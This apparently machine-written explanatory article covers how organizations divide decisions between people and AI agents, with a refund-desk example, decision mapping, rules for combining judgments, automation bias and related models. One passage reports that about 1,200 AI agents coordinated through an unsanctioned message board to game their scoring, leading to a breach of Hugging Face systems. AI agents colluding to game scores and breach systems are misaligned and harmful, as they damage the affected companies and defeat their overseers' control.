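# Human–AI organizational design: decision routines, roles and escalation when AI structures context and monitors work

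## What changes when AI holds the context and watches the work

Human–AI organizational design is the practice of deciding how to divide an organization's work between people and AI systems, which of them may make which decisions, and how to combine the results. It builds on organization design, a branch of management studies that has covered the same questions for people since the early twentieth century. Organizations now also use AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work by using tools and acting on other systems. Agents can maintain a shared context, a continuously updated record of goals, work, constraints and past decisions. They can also do execution monitoring, which means continuously comparing what people and agents are doing with what someone decided or expected. Supervisors used to do most of both jobs, and organizations designed their roles and approval rules on that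 assumption.

### Dividing work and joining it up again

*Structure in Fives* (Mintzberg, 1983) opens with the example of a potter who works alone in her basement. She has no trouble coordinating the work because she does all of it. As orders grow, she hires help, and for a while the potters coordinate by talking to each other. When there are seven people in the studio, someone trips over a pail of glaze and a batch of planters comes out fuchsia by mistake, so she appoints a studio manager. Later, an analyst splits production into assembly lines with standard instructions.

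Mintzberg defines an organization's structure as the sum of the ways it divides labor into tasks and then coordinates them. He lists five means of coordination. People can adjust to each other informally, or one person can direct the rest. The organization can also standardize the work process, the output, or the skills workers bring with them. Most organizations mix all five. Even in a highly automated factory, machines break down and a supervisor has to step in.

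A refund desk has the same elements. Suppose an online shop lets its clerks refund up to $200 without approval, and a customer wants $340 back for a coffee machine that leaked. The clerk looks up the order, reads the policy, looks at the customer's photographs and concludes that the claim is valid, but she cannot pay it herself. She sends it to her supervisor, who agrees. The shop pays the refund, and a week later someone checks that the customer returned the machine.

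That recurring sequence, in which an organization notices a matter, weighs options, acts and reviews the result, is a decision routine. The $200 figure limits the clerk's decision right, her recognized authority to make, approve, stop or reverse a given decision. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026), which applies organization theory to AI testing, distinguishes the authority to request, decide, approve, override and oblige. Different people may hold each of these over the same refund.

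A role boundary separates what one role, human or AI, may and must do from what belongs to another. For example, the clerk may not pay $340, but she must look at the photographs before she passes the claim on. An escalation path is the rule for which cases are passed on, to whom, with what information, and how the answer returns. The law sometimes sets part of this rule. From January 1, 2027, California businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

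### Rules, exceptions and the overloaded supervisor

*Organization Design* (Galbraith, 1974) is the classic account of why organizations have supervisors. Galbraith set out to explain why uncertain work and predictable work call for different forms of organization, starting from Herbert Simon's point that people can process only so much information.

When an organization understands a task beforehand, it can set a rule for handling it. If the rule grants a full refund for unopened goods within 30 days, the clerk and the warehouse don't need to discuss each return. Cases that fit no rule go up the hierarchy to someone with a wider view, who can answer them consistently. This works well while exceptions are rare, but each level of the hierarchy can handle only a limited number.

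A made-up example shows how the overload arises. The desk handles 1,000 requests a week, and 2% of them are exceptions that each take the supervisor ten minutes, so she spends a little over three hours a week on exceptions. Then the shop adds a line of secondhand machines. Nobody yet knows what counts as a defect in one, so the share of exceptions rises to 15%. The desk still gets 1,000 requests a week, but the exceptions now take 25 hours. Answers come late, and the supervisor reads each file less carefully.

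Galbraith described two ways to reduce the amount of information that has to travel. An organization can tolerate slack, such as longer waits or a more generous refund budget. It can also create self-contained units, for instance a coffee-machine team with its own technician and its own money. Or it can leave the flow as it is and increase its capacity to handle it, by investing in information systems that serve the hierarchy or by letting people settle matters sideways, clerk to warehouse, without going through a boss. (Economists later built formal models of hierarchy in a similar spirit, as a route by which hard problems reach people who know more.)

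In some uses, AI is just one more information system. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes how an adviser at the cosmetics company used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now types a prompt. But AI agents also handle exceptions, which earlier software mostly left to people. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that has been hard to automate because it depends on judgment and context, such as refund approval. Agents can also carry out the decision. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026, Amazon Web Services added agents that do both to its customer service product.

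By late 2026, agents can do much more than handle refunds. Barres et al. point to AI colleagues such as Anthropic's Claude Tag and personal agents such as Meta's Muse, which carry out complex tasks on a user's behalf. Agents can also organize themselves, sometimes without authorization. In July 2026, around 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

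It is harder to say how well agents respect an organization's own lines of authority, because few benchmarks test this. Barres and colleagues used an AI model to classify the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Only 23% claimed to include any organizational condition, such as scattered information or someone else's right to decide. The share is rising, to 33% among benchmarks published in 2026, but they mostly represent authority as a written policy and hardly include any work with colleagues. A high score on technical tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will leave a refund decision to the person authorized to make it.

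Cheaper information processing does not by itself move authority, either. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which takes up Galbraith's argument, accepts that AI may change the cost of collecting, classifying and processing information, but argues that where authority ends up depends on who can evaluate the outputs, recognize exceptions and bear responsibility. An agent could clear the supervisor's 25 hours of exceptions without settling who can do those things.

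### Three ways to handle the $340 refund

The shop could bring an agent into the routine in at least three ways. A person could approve each recommendation, or the agent could act alone within limits. The third option is shared decision capacity, where people and AI each shape several stages of a decision and neither merely approves the other's output. The table shows how the leaking coffee machine would be handled under each. "Release" means the authorized step that turns a chosen option into action.

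| Stage | A person approves each recommendation | AI acts alone within limits | Shared decision capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The agent treats the message as a refund claim | The agent does the same, under instructions a manager wrote earlier | The agent finds 40 similar complaints; the clerk asks whether this is a refund or a faulty batch |
| Evaluation | The agent picks one option | The agent picks one option and checks it against the limit | The agent compares refund, repair and replacement; the clerk adds what she learned on the phone and changes the list |
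| Release | The supervisor approves or rejects | The agent pays up to $200 and passes the $340 claim to a person | The agent releases routine payments; the supervisor releases this one and can hold further sales of the batch |
| Monitoring | No role covers it | The agent reports failed payments | The agent compares payments and returns with what people decided; a named person can stop payments |
| Review | The shop audits now and then | The shop samples past payments | The agent brings back the outcomes; people decide whether to change the limit or the policy |

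An approval step for each recommendation is easy to build and shows clearly who approved each payment. OpenAI's developer documentation describes such a step, in which the model proposes an action and then has to wait for a person's yes or no before going on. This step leaves the supervisor little to decide, however. By the time she receives the file, the agent has already settled what kind of problem this is, which evidence counts and which alternatives to drop.

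Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control that comes partly from having the relevant knowledge. A supervisor who sees only the agent's summary keeps formal authority but may lose most real authority. People also seem to push back far more often when they review a plan that can still be changed than when they approve single steps. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to take a single step but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most single steps are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that people approve carelessly, and supervisors in other settings, such as refunds, may behave differently from programmers.

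When the agent can act within limits, people no longer have to handle routine cases. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change records, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, should go to a person until confidence in the agent grows. Someone then has to decide when it has grown enough, and an organization could easily forget to assign that decision right.

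Limits of this kind also apply to each case separately. Suppose a batch of machines has a bad seal and the agent pays 300 partial refunds of $150 each. Every payment is under the $200 limit, but together they come to $45,000, which nobody decided to spend, and the shop keeps selling the machines. A cap on the weekly total would catch this particular problem, but only if someone had thought to set one, chosen the figure and agreed to respond when refunds reached it.

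Shared decision capacity is meant for cases like the bad seal, where the useful question differs from the one the customer asked. It has some support from fieldwork. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) examined three ways of overseeing AI agents in a computational biology laboratory: steering them before the work starts, monitoring them while it runs and auditing them afterwards. It found each necessary but limited. A study of one laboratory does not show that a refund desk needs all three, but it counts against relying on a single approval for all oversight.

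Once people and AI both work on several stages, naming a final approver settles who approves the $340 but not several other questions. If the agent files the complaint as a refund and the clerk thinks it is a safety matter, the shop has to decide which version goes into the shared context that the next clerk and the next agent will rely on. If monitoring turns up the bad seal at two in the morning, it has to decide who may stop the payments and who may restart them. The clerk used to notice the odd cases and send them up. If the agent now notices them, the shop has to decide whether they still go through her and whether she remains responsible for reading the photographs.

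*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls part of what is missing an "interface organization", a set of rules specifying which agent outputs may enter human work, what evidence and uncertainty must accompany them, what permissions the agents hold and where human judgment stays mandatory. Agents may follow such written rules less reliably than a clerk would, though. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents keep to their assigned roles with limited consistency over long exchanges, and that standard theories of organization design do not yet account for this.

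Sharing isn't always the best choice. It takes people's time, and when several parties shape a decision, it can be hard to tell whose decision it was. A shop with few unusual refunds would probably do well with a limit and an occasional audit. For a rare, grave decision, a single accountable approver who reads the whole file may be worth the delay. By Galbraith's reasoning, sharing should be worthwhile in work uncertain enough that the framing keeps going wrong.

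### Where the question comes from

*Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026), published in August by a group at the University of Hong Kong and the company OptiMax AI, proposes an architecture in which AI takes part in a decision through a five-stage cycle, from framing its purpose to learning from its results. In their research agenda, Shen and colleagues argue that keeping humans in the loop, or assigning a final approver to an automated recommendation, does not cover what happens to an organization under such a system. They write that decision routines, role boundaries, escalation paths, audit structures and learning processes "may need to be redesigned" when AI continuously structures context, evaluates actions, monitors execution and feeds the consequences back into later decisions.

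The "may" is important because the paper is a research agenda and does not report an organization that redesigned itself in this way and did better as a result. Its industrial cases illustrate the architecture. For one of them, the control of vehicles that carry material around a chip factory, Shen and colleagues report design and simulation evidence but no field validation of the complete system. They leave open which decisions can stay within preauthorized limits, which need human approval or escalation, and which an organization should withhold altogether.

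Limited practical experience points the same way. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) relays an account from Microsoft's Katy George that the company's own rollout of its Copilot assistant lost momentum until engineers studied how salespeople actually worked and redesigned around those workflows.

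## Mapping how a decision is made now

An organization that wants to change who makes a decision first needs a description of how people make it now. Microsoft's engineers similarly had to find out how salespeople worked before they could fit an AI assistant to that work.

The best unit to describe is one recurring decision, such as what to do about a faulty machine. A department or a job is too large, because the people at a single desk make many decisions with different owners and rules. The table describes the $340 refund from the online shop.

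| Element | What to write down | The leaking coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the decision | A customer reports a leak and asks for her money back |
| Owner | Who answers for the result | The refund supervisor |
| Inputs | What the decider looks at, and where it comes from | Order record, photographs, refund policy, a phone call |
| Options | The choices people really consider | Pay or refuse; repair and replacement rarely come up |
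| Limits | Rules, budgets and deadlines that exclude options | The clerk may pay up to $200 |
| Release | The step that turns the choice into action, and who takes it | The supervisor approves the payment |
| Execution | Who or what carries it out | The payment system pays; the warehouse receives the machine |
| Review | Who checks the result, and when | Someone checks a week later that the machine came back |

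The last row is incomplete because it has "someone" where a role should be. If the shop cannot name the person who does the check, the check may be happening only in quiet weeks.

The map names the person who holds the decision right at each step. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argue that when decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, organizations guard against self-interested decisions by separating the people who propose and carry out a decision from those who approve and monitor it. In a small firm where one or two owners hold all the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them handle all four steps.

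Fama and Jensen's argument applies only partly to AI agents. It seems to count against letting one agent propose, approve, pay and audit a refund, because the agent bears none of the loss from a bad one. But Fama and Jensen were concerned with people who might serve their own interests, and an agent can also go wrong by misreading a photograph.

The safer way to map a decision is to trace ten or twenty finished cases, including a few awkward ones, from trigger to review with the people who handled them. A map based only on the written procedure will miss the exceptions that experienced staff make but don't record.

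Public bodies also have to find the legal basis for each step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) tells Australian government agencies to mark where a decision involves judgment or discretion, and to identify the legal authority both for making the decision and for automating it. The wording of a law often shows where there is discretion, for instance by saying that an official "may" do something or must judge whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for officials who instruct Australia's legislative drafters, states that a system that itself makes an administrative decision needs express authority in legislation.

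A shop can automate refunds without a statute, but it faces a similar problem. A manager set the $200 limit for clerks, who talk to customers and remember last week's claims. Someone has to decide separately whether an AI agent may use the same limit.

### The five stages of the Enactive Decision Cycle

Shen and colleagues' Enactive Decision Cycle is useful for showing how one part of a decision affects the next, which a list of elements does not show. The cycle is part of their framework, Enactive AI, which has two models of the organization. The Organizational World covers goals, policies, commitments and decision rights. The Site World covers operations, such as stock, vehicles, capacity and the actions that are possible right now. Schema Intelligence, the third component, translates between them, so that an aim like protecting service in priority regions becomes a list of projects, parts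 and deadlines. The cycle takes a decision through these components in five stages, although a case can pause, go back a stage or move up to someone with more authority.

During intent framing, people settle the decision's purpose, owner and scope, which trade-offs they accept and how they will review it. AI can propose courses of action and project their effects on other units, but Shen and colleagues do not treat it as a source of goals. A bad frame can cause what they call objective drift, where a unit improves its own metric but neglects the broader purpose. For example, if managers judged a refund desk on minutes per claim, its staff would settle the coffee-machine claim quickly and never ask about the seal.

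State grounding connects the aim to current facts. AI gathers the relevant records, links them and marks which are old, uncertain or in conflict. People still need to challenge this evidence. For example, a clerk may know that the "delivery date" in the order system is really the day the parcel left the warehouse.

In action evaluation, AI removes options that nobody could carry out and estimates the effects of the rest. It presents cost, delay and safety separately rather than as one score, so that people can reweigh them if priorities change. When the evidence is out of date or the options are too close to tell apart, the system should report an exception instead of recommending one. A feasible option may still not be permitted. For example, the warehouse may have a replacement machine ready to ship, but the shop has promised it to another customer. An authorized person then has to decide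 whether to break that promise.

Operational enactment covers the release and what follows it. Just before release, AI checks again that the option still works, since stock that was available in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. Afterwards, it records delays, overrides and failures. An authorized person keeps the right to release and can exercise it in advance by setting a limit for routine cases.

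Finally, feedback learning compares what people expected with what happened. AI can update estimates, such as how long a repair takes, but changing the refund limit, the policy or a decision right requires an authorized decision. Shen and colleagues also caution that even a complete record does not prove that a decision caused a result, especially when results come late or several actions overlap.

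Before it has any AI, an organization can use these stages to map how it makes decisions today. At the refund desk, the map would show that the evaluation stage covers only two options, paying and refusing, and that the manager who wrote the policy never learns the outcomes.

### Recommended, approved, commanded and realized

Shen and colleagues distinguish four versions of an action. The recommended action is what the system proposed, the approved action is what an authorized person agreed to, the commanded action is the instruction that was sent, and the realized action is what happened.

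Suppose the agent recommends a refund of $340. The supervisor approves $300 because the customer is keeping the grinder that came with the machine. The clerk enters the $300 as store credit by mistake, and since the customer has closed her store account, she gets nothing. The agent's recommendation was close to what the supervisor wanted, and the shop needs to fix the payment screen. But if it keeps only the recommendation and the customer's angry email, it will probably conclude that the agent misjudged the claim.

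The four versions may be in different places, such as the agent's log, an email, the payment system and a bank statement. The map should show where each one is kept, because the organization can't later compare records it didn't keep.

### A parts shortage across provinces

Shen and colleagues apply the cycle to a large, unnamed Chinese telecommunications operator. The operator builds base stations, keeps spare parts for repairs, and supplies phones and routers to shops. It contracts mainly with first-tier suppliers, but several of these may depend on the same second-tier manufacturer. Suppliers that look separate in the contracts can therefore fail at the same time.

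In the scenario, a natural disaster or political event cuts the output of a second-tier supplier whose component goes into equipment from several first-tier firms. Managers first frame the decision by choosing which network projects, service commitments and shops to prioritize, how much cost and delay to accept, and who may authorize what.

The AI then traces the component through parts lists to the equipment, orders and projects that need it. It separates free stock from stock that a project has reserved, and estimates how long supplies will last. It also distinguishes confirmed production stops from unverified delays and from risks with incomplete evidence. The managers get a list of threatened commitments with dates, which is more useful here than a risk score for the supplier.

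One province holds parts for a project that has not started construction, while another province with higher priority is short of maintenance spares. The operator could move the stock and reschedule the project, but this might leave the sending province close to its own minimum stock level. The system compares the transfer with speeding up shipping, using a substitute component, dividing the suppliers' limited capacity differently and postponing less urgent work. Some options are not feasible, for example because a substitute lacks certification or no transport is available.

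Both the provincial subsidiaries concerned and the relevant corporate departments have to confirm the transfer before it can be released. A substitute component would need technical validation, and an emergency purchase would need contractual, financial and compliance review. The units' priorities differ, as construction teams may hold on to equipment for their projects while the consumer business wants phones in the shops.

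Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system recommends moving 120 parts. The sending province agrees to 90, and the operator orders a shipment of 90. Only 70 arrive, because the warehouse had put 20 on hold for inspection. If the receiving province then runs short, the reason could be the recommendation, the sending province's reduction or the inspection hold. Shen and colleagues do not say what happens if the sending province refuses or answers too late, so a map of this decision would need an extra line for that.

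The results of a decision feed into later decisions on three time scales. In the short term, the operator moves stock, arranges transport and adjusts projects while the disruption lasts. In the medium term, repeated problems lead it to revise its safety stocks, its division of orders among suppliers and its list of critical materials. In the long term, it reconsiders how many suppliers it needs, which equipment technology to build on, where its warehouses should be and how it governs all this. Deliveries can update estimates of shipping times right away, but short-term feedback must not change long-term policy without authorization. Each time scale probably needs its own owner on the map, because the person who can reroute a truck rarely has the authority to drop a supplier.

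The case illustrates the framework but does not test it. Shen and colleagues give no results for the operator. They report measured savings at the retailer JD.com, but say that causal validation of the complete framework remains to be done. Some of them are also affiliated with the company OptiMax AI. The University of Hong Kong's *Data-driven AI Supply Chain Management Platform* describes it as a maker of AI for supply chains and manufacturing, and lists Shen as principal investigator.

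### Hard tasks and hard organizations

Moving 90 parts from one warehouse to another is easy, but finding out whose they are and getting three units to agree is hard. In a November 2026 paper, Barres and colleagues call this organizational task difficulty. Technical task difficulty is what remains once someone has supplied the objective, the inputs and the authority to act.

Their example is an employee in human resources who has to determine service dates for a group of staff after a merger. A service date is the day from which an employer counts someone's years of work. It may be trivial to calculate, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first. Technical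 and organizational difficulty can vary independently. For example, a complex engineering problem with a complete specification is technically hard but organizationally simple.

Barres and colleagues list six conditions that make work organizationally difficult, and these make a good checklist for mapping how a decision is made. The last column shows how many of 522 prominent AI benchmarks claim to include each condition.

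| Condition | Question for the map | In the parts shortage | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whose work does this depend on, and who depends on it? | One province's repairs depend on another's building schedule | 19 |
| Information structure | Who holds the facts, and do the sources agree? | Records show the stock; the project team knows if it can wait | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve, override or oblige? | Provinces and headquarters must all consent | 27 |
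| Temporal structure | What has to happen first, and by when? | Parts must arrive before the spares run out | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Who gains or loses from each option? | The sending province takes on a risk for another's benefit | 44 |
| Environmental dynamism | What could change before the work is done? | The supplier's capacity falls again; a road closes | 45 |

Interdependence takes three forms, each needing more coordination than the last. It is pooled when clerks each handle their own refunds, because they contribute to the same result but rarely need each other. It is sequential when the clerk's file goes to the supervisor. It is reciprocal between the two provinces, because each has to keep adjusting as the other's plans change. An arrow on a flowchart shows a sequence well but easily hides this back-and-forth.

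Adding up the six answers would be a mistake. Barres and colleagues point out that a task with many participants can be easy to coordinate if their work is largely independent. They also take the existing division of work as given, so the checklist describes the conditions around a role but doesn't show whether the role makes sense.

Judging by the benchmark counts, AI developers test little of this. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) claim any of the six conditions, and 60 of those claim just one. Only four have colleagues who hold knowledge the agent needs. The 27 benchmarks with an authority structure all represent formal authority, not real authority. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests built on real professional work, claim none of the six conditions because the agent works alone with all its materials supplied.

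These figures may be somewhat too low because they are based on each benchmark's paper, which may leave out conditions that the test contains. The conditions that researchers have measured can make a large difference. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test by Barres and others, success fell by 18% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and by 25% for its o4-mini when the model had to guide a user instead of doing everything itself. Both models are old, and newer ones may cope better. Still, an organization that fills in the table will have to test most of the conditions itself.

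### Signs of a poor map

An approval that nobody can explain is one of the clearest signs that the map is missing a reason or that the approval has none. The person drawing the map can ask each approver what they check, what they would refuse and when they last refused something. If the only answer is that these files have always gone through finance, the approval is still unexplained.

An approval step can look pointless to the people involved and still exist to meet a regulatory requirement, so it is worth finding out why a step exists before removing it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a long-running research program on software teams, explains that regulators commonly require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change.

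Other approvals seem only to add delay. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which found that software teams needing outside approval delivered more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. These correlations are weak evidence about refunds or spare parts, because companies with fragile systems may demand more approvals. DORA also found that teams perform better when members clearly understand the approval process, which is a reason to map even the approvals that will stay.

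Staff often know which steps are needless. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that as companies grow and add managers, "unneeded processes get layered on", and he asked employees to email him examples. In about a year the company received more than 1,500 reports and changed about 455 processes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). These counts don't measure whether the new processes worked better, but asking employees took very little effort.

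Inconsistent answers are another sign. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to cite the law or policy behind every rule in an automated system, and notes that writing out the rules sometimes reveals that staff have applied a policy inconsistently or that the policy itself has anomalies. If one clerk refunds leaking machines in full and another deducts for use, the policy's owner has to choose between the two versions, not the person drawing the map. Otherwise the agent will apply a rule the owner never chose. Similar trouble arises when two computer systems define "income" or "delivered" differently.

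A simple way to check the finished map is to give it and ten new claims to a clerk who did not help draw it. She predicts who will handle each claim, what they will look at and who will release the payment, and the shop compares her predictions with what happens. The claims she gets wrong are the place to look for a rule or person missing from the map.

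## Dividing a decision between people and AI

Once the online shop has mapped its refund routine, it can choose which judgments to hand to an AI agent and how to combine the agent's judgments with a clerk's. The choice affects which mistakes get through and how closely the clerk looks at the claims.

### Four forms of divided decision

An organization can delegate a decision to AI entirely, let AI go first and a person second, let the person go first, or have both judge and combine their answers by a rule. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) distinguishes these forms and bases the choice between them on five conditions: how precisely the organization can specify what it wants, how far people need to understand the decision, how many options there are, how quickly an answer is needed, and whether the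 same case must always get the same answer. The table mostly follows the account of this argument in Carpanese's thesis, *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making*.

| Form | Conditions that favor it | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Speed is critical; many options; a precise goal; repeatable answers; accuracy matters more than explanation | Fraud detection; prices that change with demand | People may not be able to say why a decision came out as it did |
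| AI, then a person | More options than people could go through; a precise goal; time for a person to choose and explain | AI shortlists job applicants and people interview them | AI may drop a good option before anyone sees it; answers are less repeatable |
| A person, then AI | A few options the person trusts, with a lot of data on each | Managers name a few takeover targets and AI analyzes their finances | AI may amplify the person's bias; the result may be hard to explain unless a person checks it |
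| Aggregated judgment | People and AI have different knowledge to contribute | Directors and an algorithm each assess an investment | Each case needs two judgments, and someone has to choose the rule |

Carpanese's example of aggregated judgment is Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm that treated an algorithm called VITAL as a member of its board. The algorithm assessed the numbers, while the human directors considered matters such as ethics and reputation.

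The conditions date from 2019, and language models have since changed some of them. An agent can now write out reasons for every refund, but a plausible reason may not be the one that produced the decision.

Some decisions stay with people because they involve trade-offs between goals. MIT CISR, a research center on information systems, describes an AI agent at the telecommunications company One NZ that analyzes network data and recommends how to manage power use. People make the decision because it requires weighing reliable service against cost, customer experience and infrastructure priorities.

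The order also affects how people feel about the work. Carpanese describes a survey by Jain, Garg and Khera in which people trusted AI least when it judged a case first and a person then repeated the same task. Roles were clearest when people and AI did different tasks at the same time. Respondents were reacting to situations described to them, so the survey offers little evidence on which order produces better decisions.

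### How the rule changes the errors

Suppose the refund desk receives 1,000 claims and 100 of them are bad, meaning the shop should refuse them. The AI misses 10% of the bad claims and wrongly flags 8% of the good ones. The clerk misses 20% and wrongly flags 5%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the clerk is equally likely to miss a bad claim whether or not the AI missed it.

The shop could hold a payment if either of them flags the claim. A bad claim then gets through only if both miss it, which happens to 100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 claims. A good claim goes through only if both clear it, which happens to 900 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 787 claims, so the shop wrongly holds about 113.

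Or the shop could hold a payment only if both flag the claim. It would then catch 100 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 bad claims and miss 28, but it would wrongly hold only 900 × 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 4 good ones.

| Rule | Bad claims missed, of 100 | Good claims held, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 72 |
| Clerk alone | 20 | 45 |
| Either may flag | 2 | 113 |
| Both must flag | 28 | 4 |

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies the same trade-off in whole organizations. People sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and the way an organization connects its decision makers affects how these errors add up. The paper compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one decision maker can approve it. Adding a level to a hierarchy screens out more bad projects but also more good ones. In a 1984 version of the paper,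 Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favor polyarchies to be more plausible, but this is a general result, and a shop where fraud is expensive could still prefer a hierarchy.

The two are easy to mix up in a written rule. "Either may flag" is the hierarchy, even though it sounds permissive, because a payment then needs clearance from both the AI and the clerk. The shop should write down what happens to the money when the AI and the clerk disagree.

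The best rule depends on the cost of each error. With the figures in the table, and leaving out the clerk's wages, "both must flag" is cheapest if a missed bad claim costs less than about 3.8 times as much as wrongly holding a good one. "Either may flag" is cheapest if it costs more than about 5.2 times as much. Between those ratios, using the AI alone is cheapest. The clerk's errors are independent of the AI's, and she catches 8 of the 10 bad claims it misses, but acting on her flags also delays payment to 41 more customers with good claims.

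If the AI's and the clerk's errors are independent, the order of their judgments affects her workload but not the totals. If the AI goes first and she reads only the 162 claims it flagged, the rule is "both must flag". The rule is the same if she goes first and the AI checks only the claims she flagged, but she has to read all 1,000. If the AI goes first and she reads the 838 claims it cleared, the rule is "either may flag". A manager who asks a clerk to "review the AI's work" should therefore specify whether she should check the claims it flagged or the ones it cleared.

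A third judgment can reduce both kinds of error. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, where the organization also chooses how many members must agree and weighs better decisions against the cost of more evaluation. At the refund desk, a second clerk who is as accurate as the first could settle the roughly 136 cases where the AI and the first clerk disagree. If the second clerk's errors are also independent, the shop misses about 7 bad claims and wrongly holds about 9 good ones, fewer of each than with the AI or one clerk alone.

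### Automation bias and dependent errors

In practice, errors are often not independent. Suppose the clerk misses half of the bad claims that the AI missed. She still misses 20 overall, but 5 of them are among the 10 that the AI missed, so "either may flag" misses 5 bad claims instead of 2. To calculate this, the shop has to multiply the AI's miss rate by the clerk's miss rate on the claims the AI missed, which can be much higher than her overall miss rate.

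Overlapping errors hurt the two rules differently. "Both must flag" actually misses slightly fewer bad claims, 25 instead of 28, because there are fewer claims that only one of them catches. But the clerk becomes less valuable as a safety net. A missed bad claim now has to cost more than about 8.3 times as much as a wrongly held good one, up from 5.2, before it pays to let her flag claims that the AI cleared. (This assumes that their wrong flags are still independent.)

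Errors can overlap because a case is hard for everyone. If the customer's photograph is blurry, both the AI and the clerk may misread it. Errors can also overlap because the clerk has seen the AI's answer and shows automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. In the extreme case, a clerk who always agrees with the AI leaves the shop with the same 10 missed claims and 72 wrongly held ones it would have without her, plus the cost of her wages.

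The work probably encourages this. Only 10 of the 838 claims that the AI clears are bad, so a clerk who checks them sees about 83 good claims for every bad one. She probably reads the last hundred less carefully than the first.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés and found that biased hiring recommendations from AI changed their decisions. This is a problem for any organization that counts on a human reviewer to correct the AI's bias, because the reviewer may repeat it.

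The shop can reduce automation bias by having the clerk record her judgment before she sees the AI's. This takes more time, because she can't skip the easy claims, and it doesn't help when the photographs are blurry. A second clerk or a phone call to the customer may help more in those cases.

A simple sign of automation bias is too little disagreement. At the error rates above, the clerk and the AI should disagree on about 136 of 1,000 claims if they judge independently. If they disagree on only 20, she is probably following its answers. To check, the shop can hide the AI's answer on a random sample of claims and see whether she disagrees with it more often. Counting the errors they share takes much longer, because the AI misses only 10 bad claims per 1,000 and the shop may not learn about them for months.

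### Authority and the effort to find out

A clerk may also look less closely because her findings rarely matter. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyzes this with an economic model of an organization with one employee and one AI. At first, neither knows which of several options is good. The more effort the employee makes, the more likely she is to find out. The AI finds out with a fixed probability, E, at no extra cost. The organization decides which of them has the final say.

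If the AI has authority, the employee's findings count only when the AI has found nothing. If she has authority, they always count, and she falls back on the AI's choice only when she has nothing herself. She keeps making an effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings:

- AI has authority: marginal cost of effort = (1 − E) × b
- Employee has authority: marginal cost of effort = (1 − βE) × b

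Here b is her gain from the option she likes best, and β is the share of that gain she gets from the AI's choice. Since β is at most 1, she makes at least as much effort with authority as without it.

In the simplest version of the model, b is 1 and the marginal cost equals the person's chance of success. Without AI, she always finds a good option. If an AI that finds one 60% of the time has authority, she lets her own success rate fall to 40%, and together they find a good option in only 76% of cases. If she has authority instead and values the AI's choices nearly as much as her own (β = 0.9), her success rate is 46%, only slightly higher. If she values them half as much as her own (β = 0.5), her success rate rises to 70%, because she has more reason to avoid them.

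A better AI can leave an organization worse off if people stop investigating the cases it can't handle. Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI from this. Replacement AI is good enough to have authority, and the organization should make it as good as possible. Augmentation AI is weaker and helps an employee who keeps authority and whose effort hardly depends on how good the AI is. Unreliable AI has authority, but the organization deliberately makes it worse than it could be so that the employee stays alert. With antagonistic AI, the employee has authority, and the AI is biased toward options she dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them.

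Paying clerks for the errors they find is probably a better way to keep them alert than buying bad software, but the model leaves out pay, job design and communication. It also assumes that employees investigate only as far as their findings change the outcome to their benefit, while many people care about doing the job well. The model is more useful as a warning that a pilot project can look better than the routine will a year later, because clerks who used to decide every claim themselves may still investigate thoroughly in the first month.

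### What experiments found

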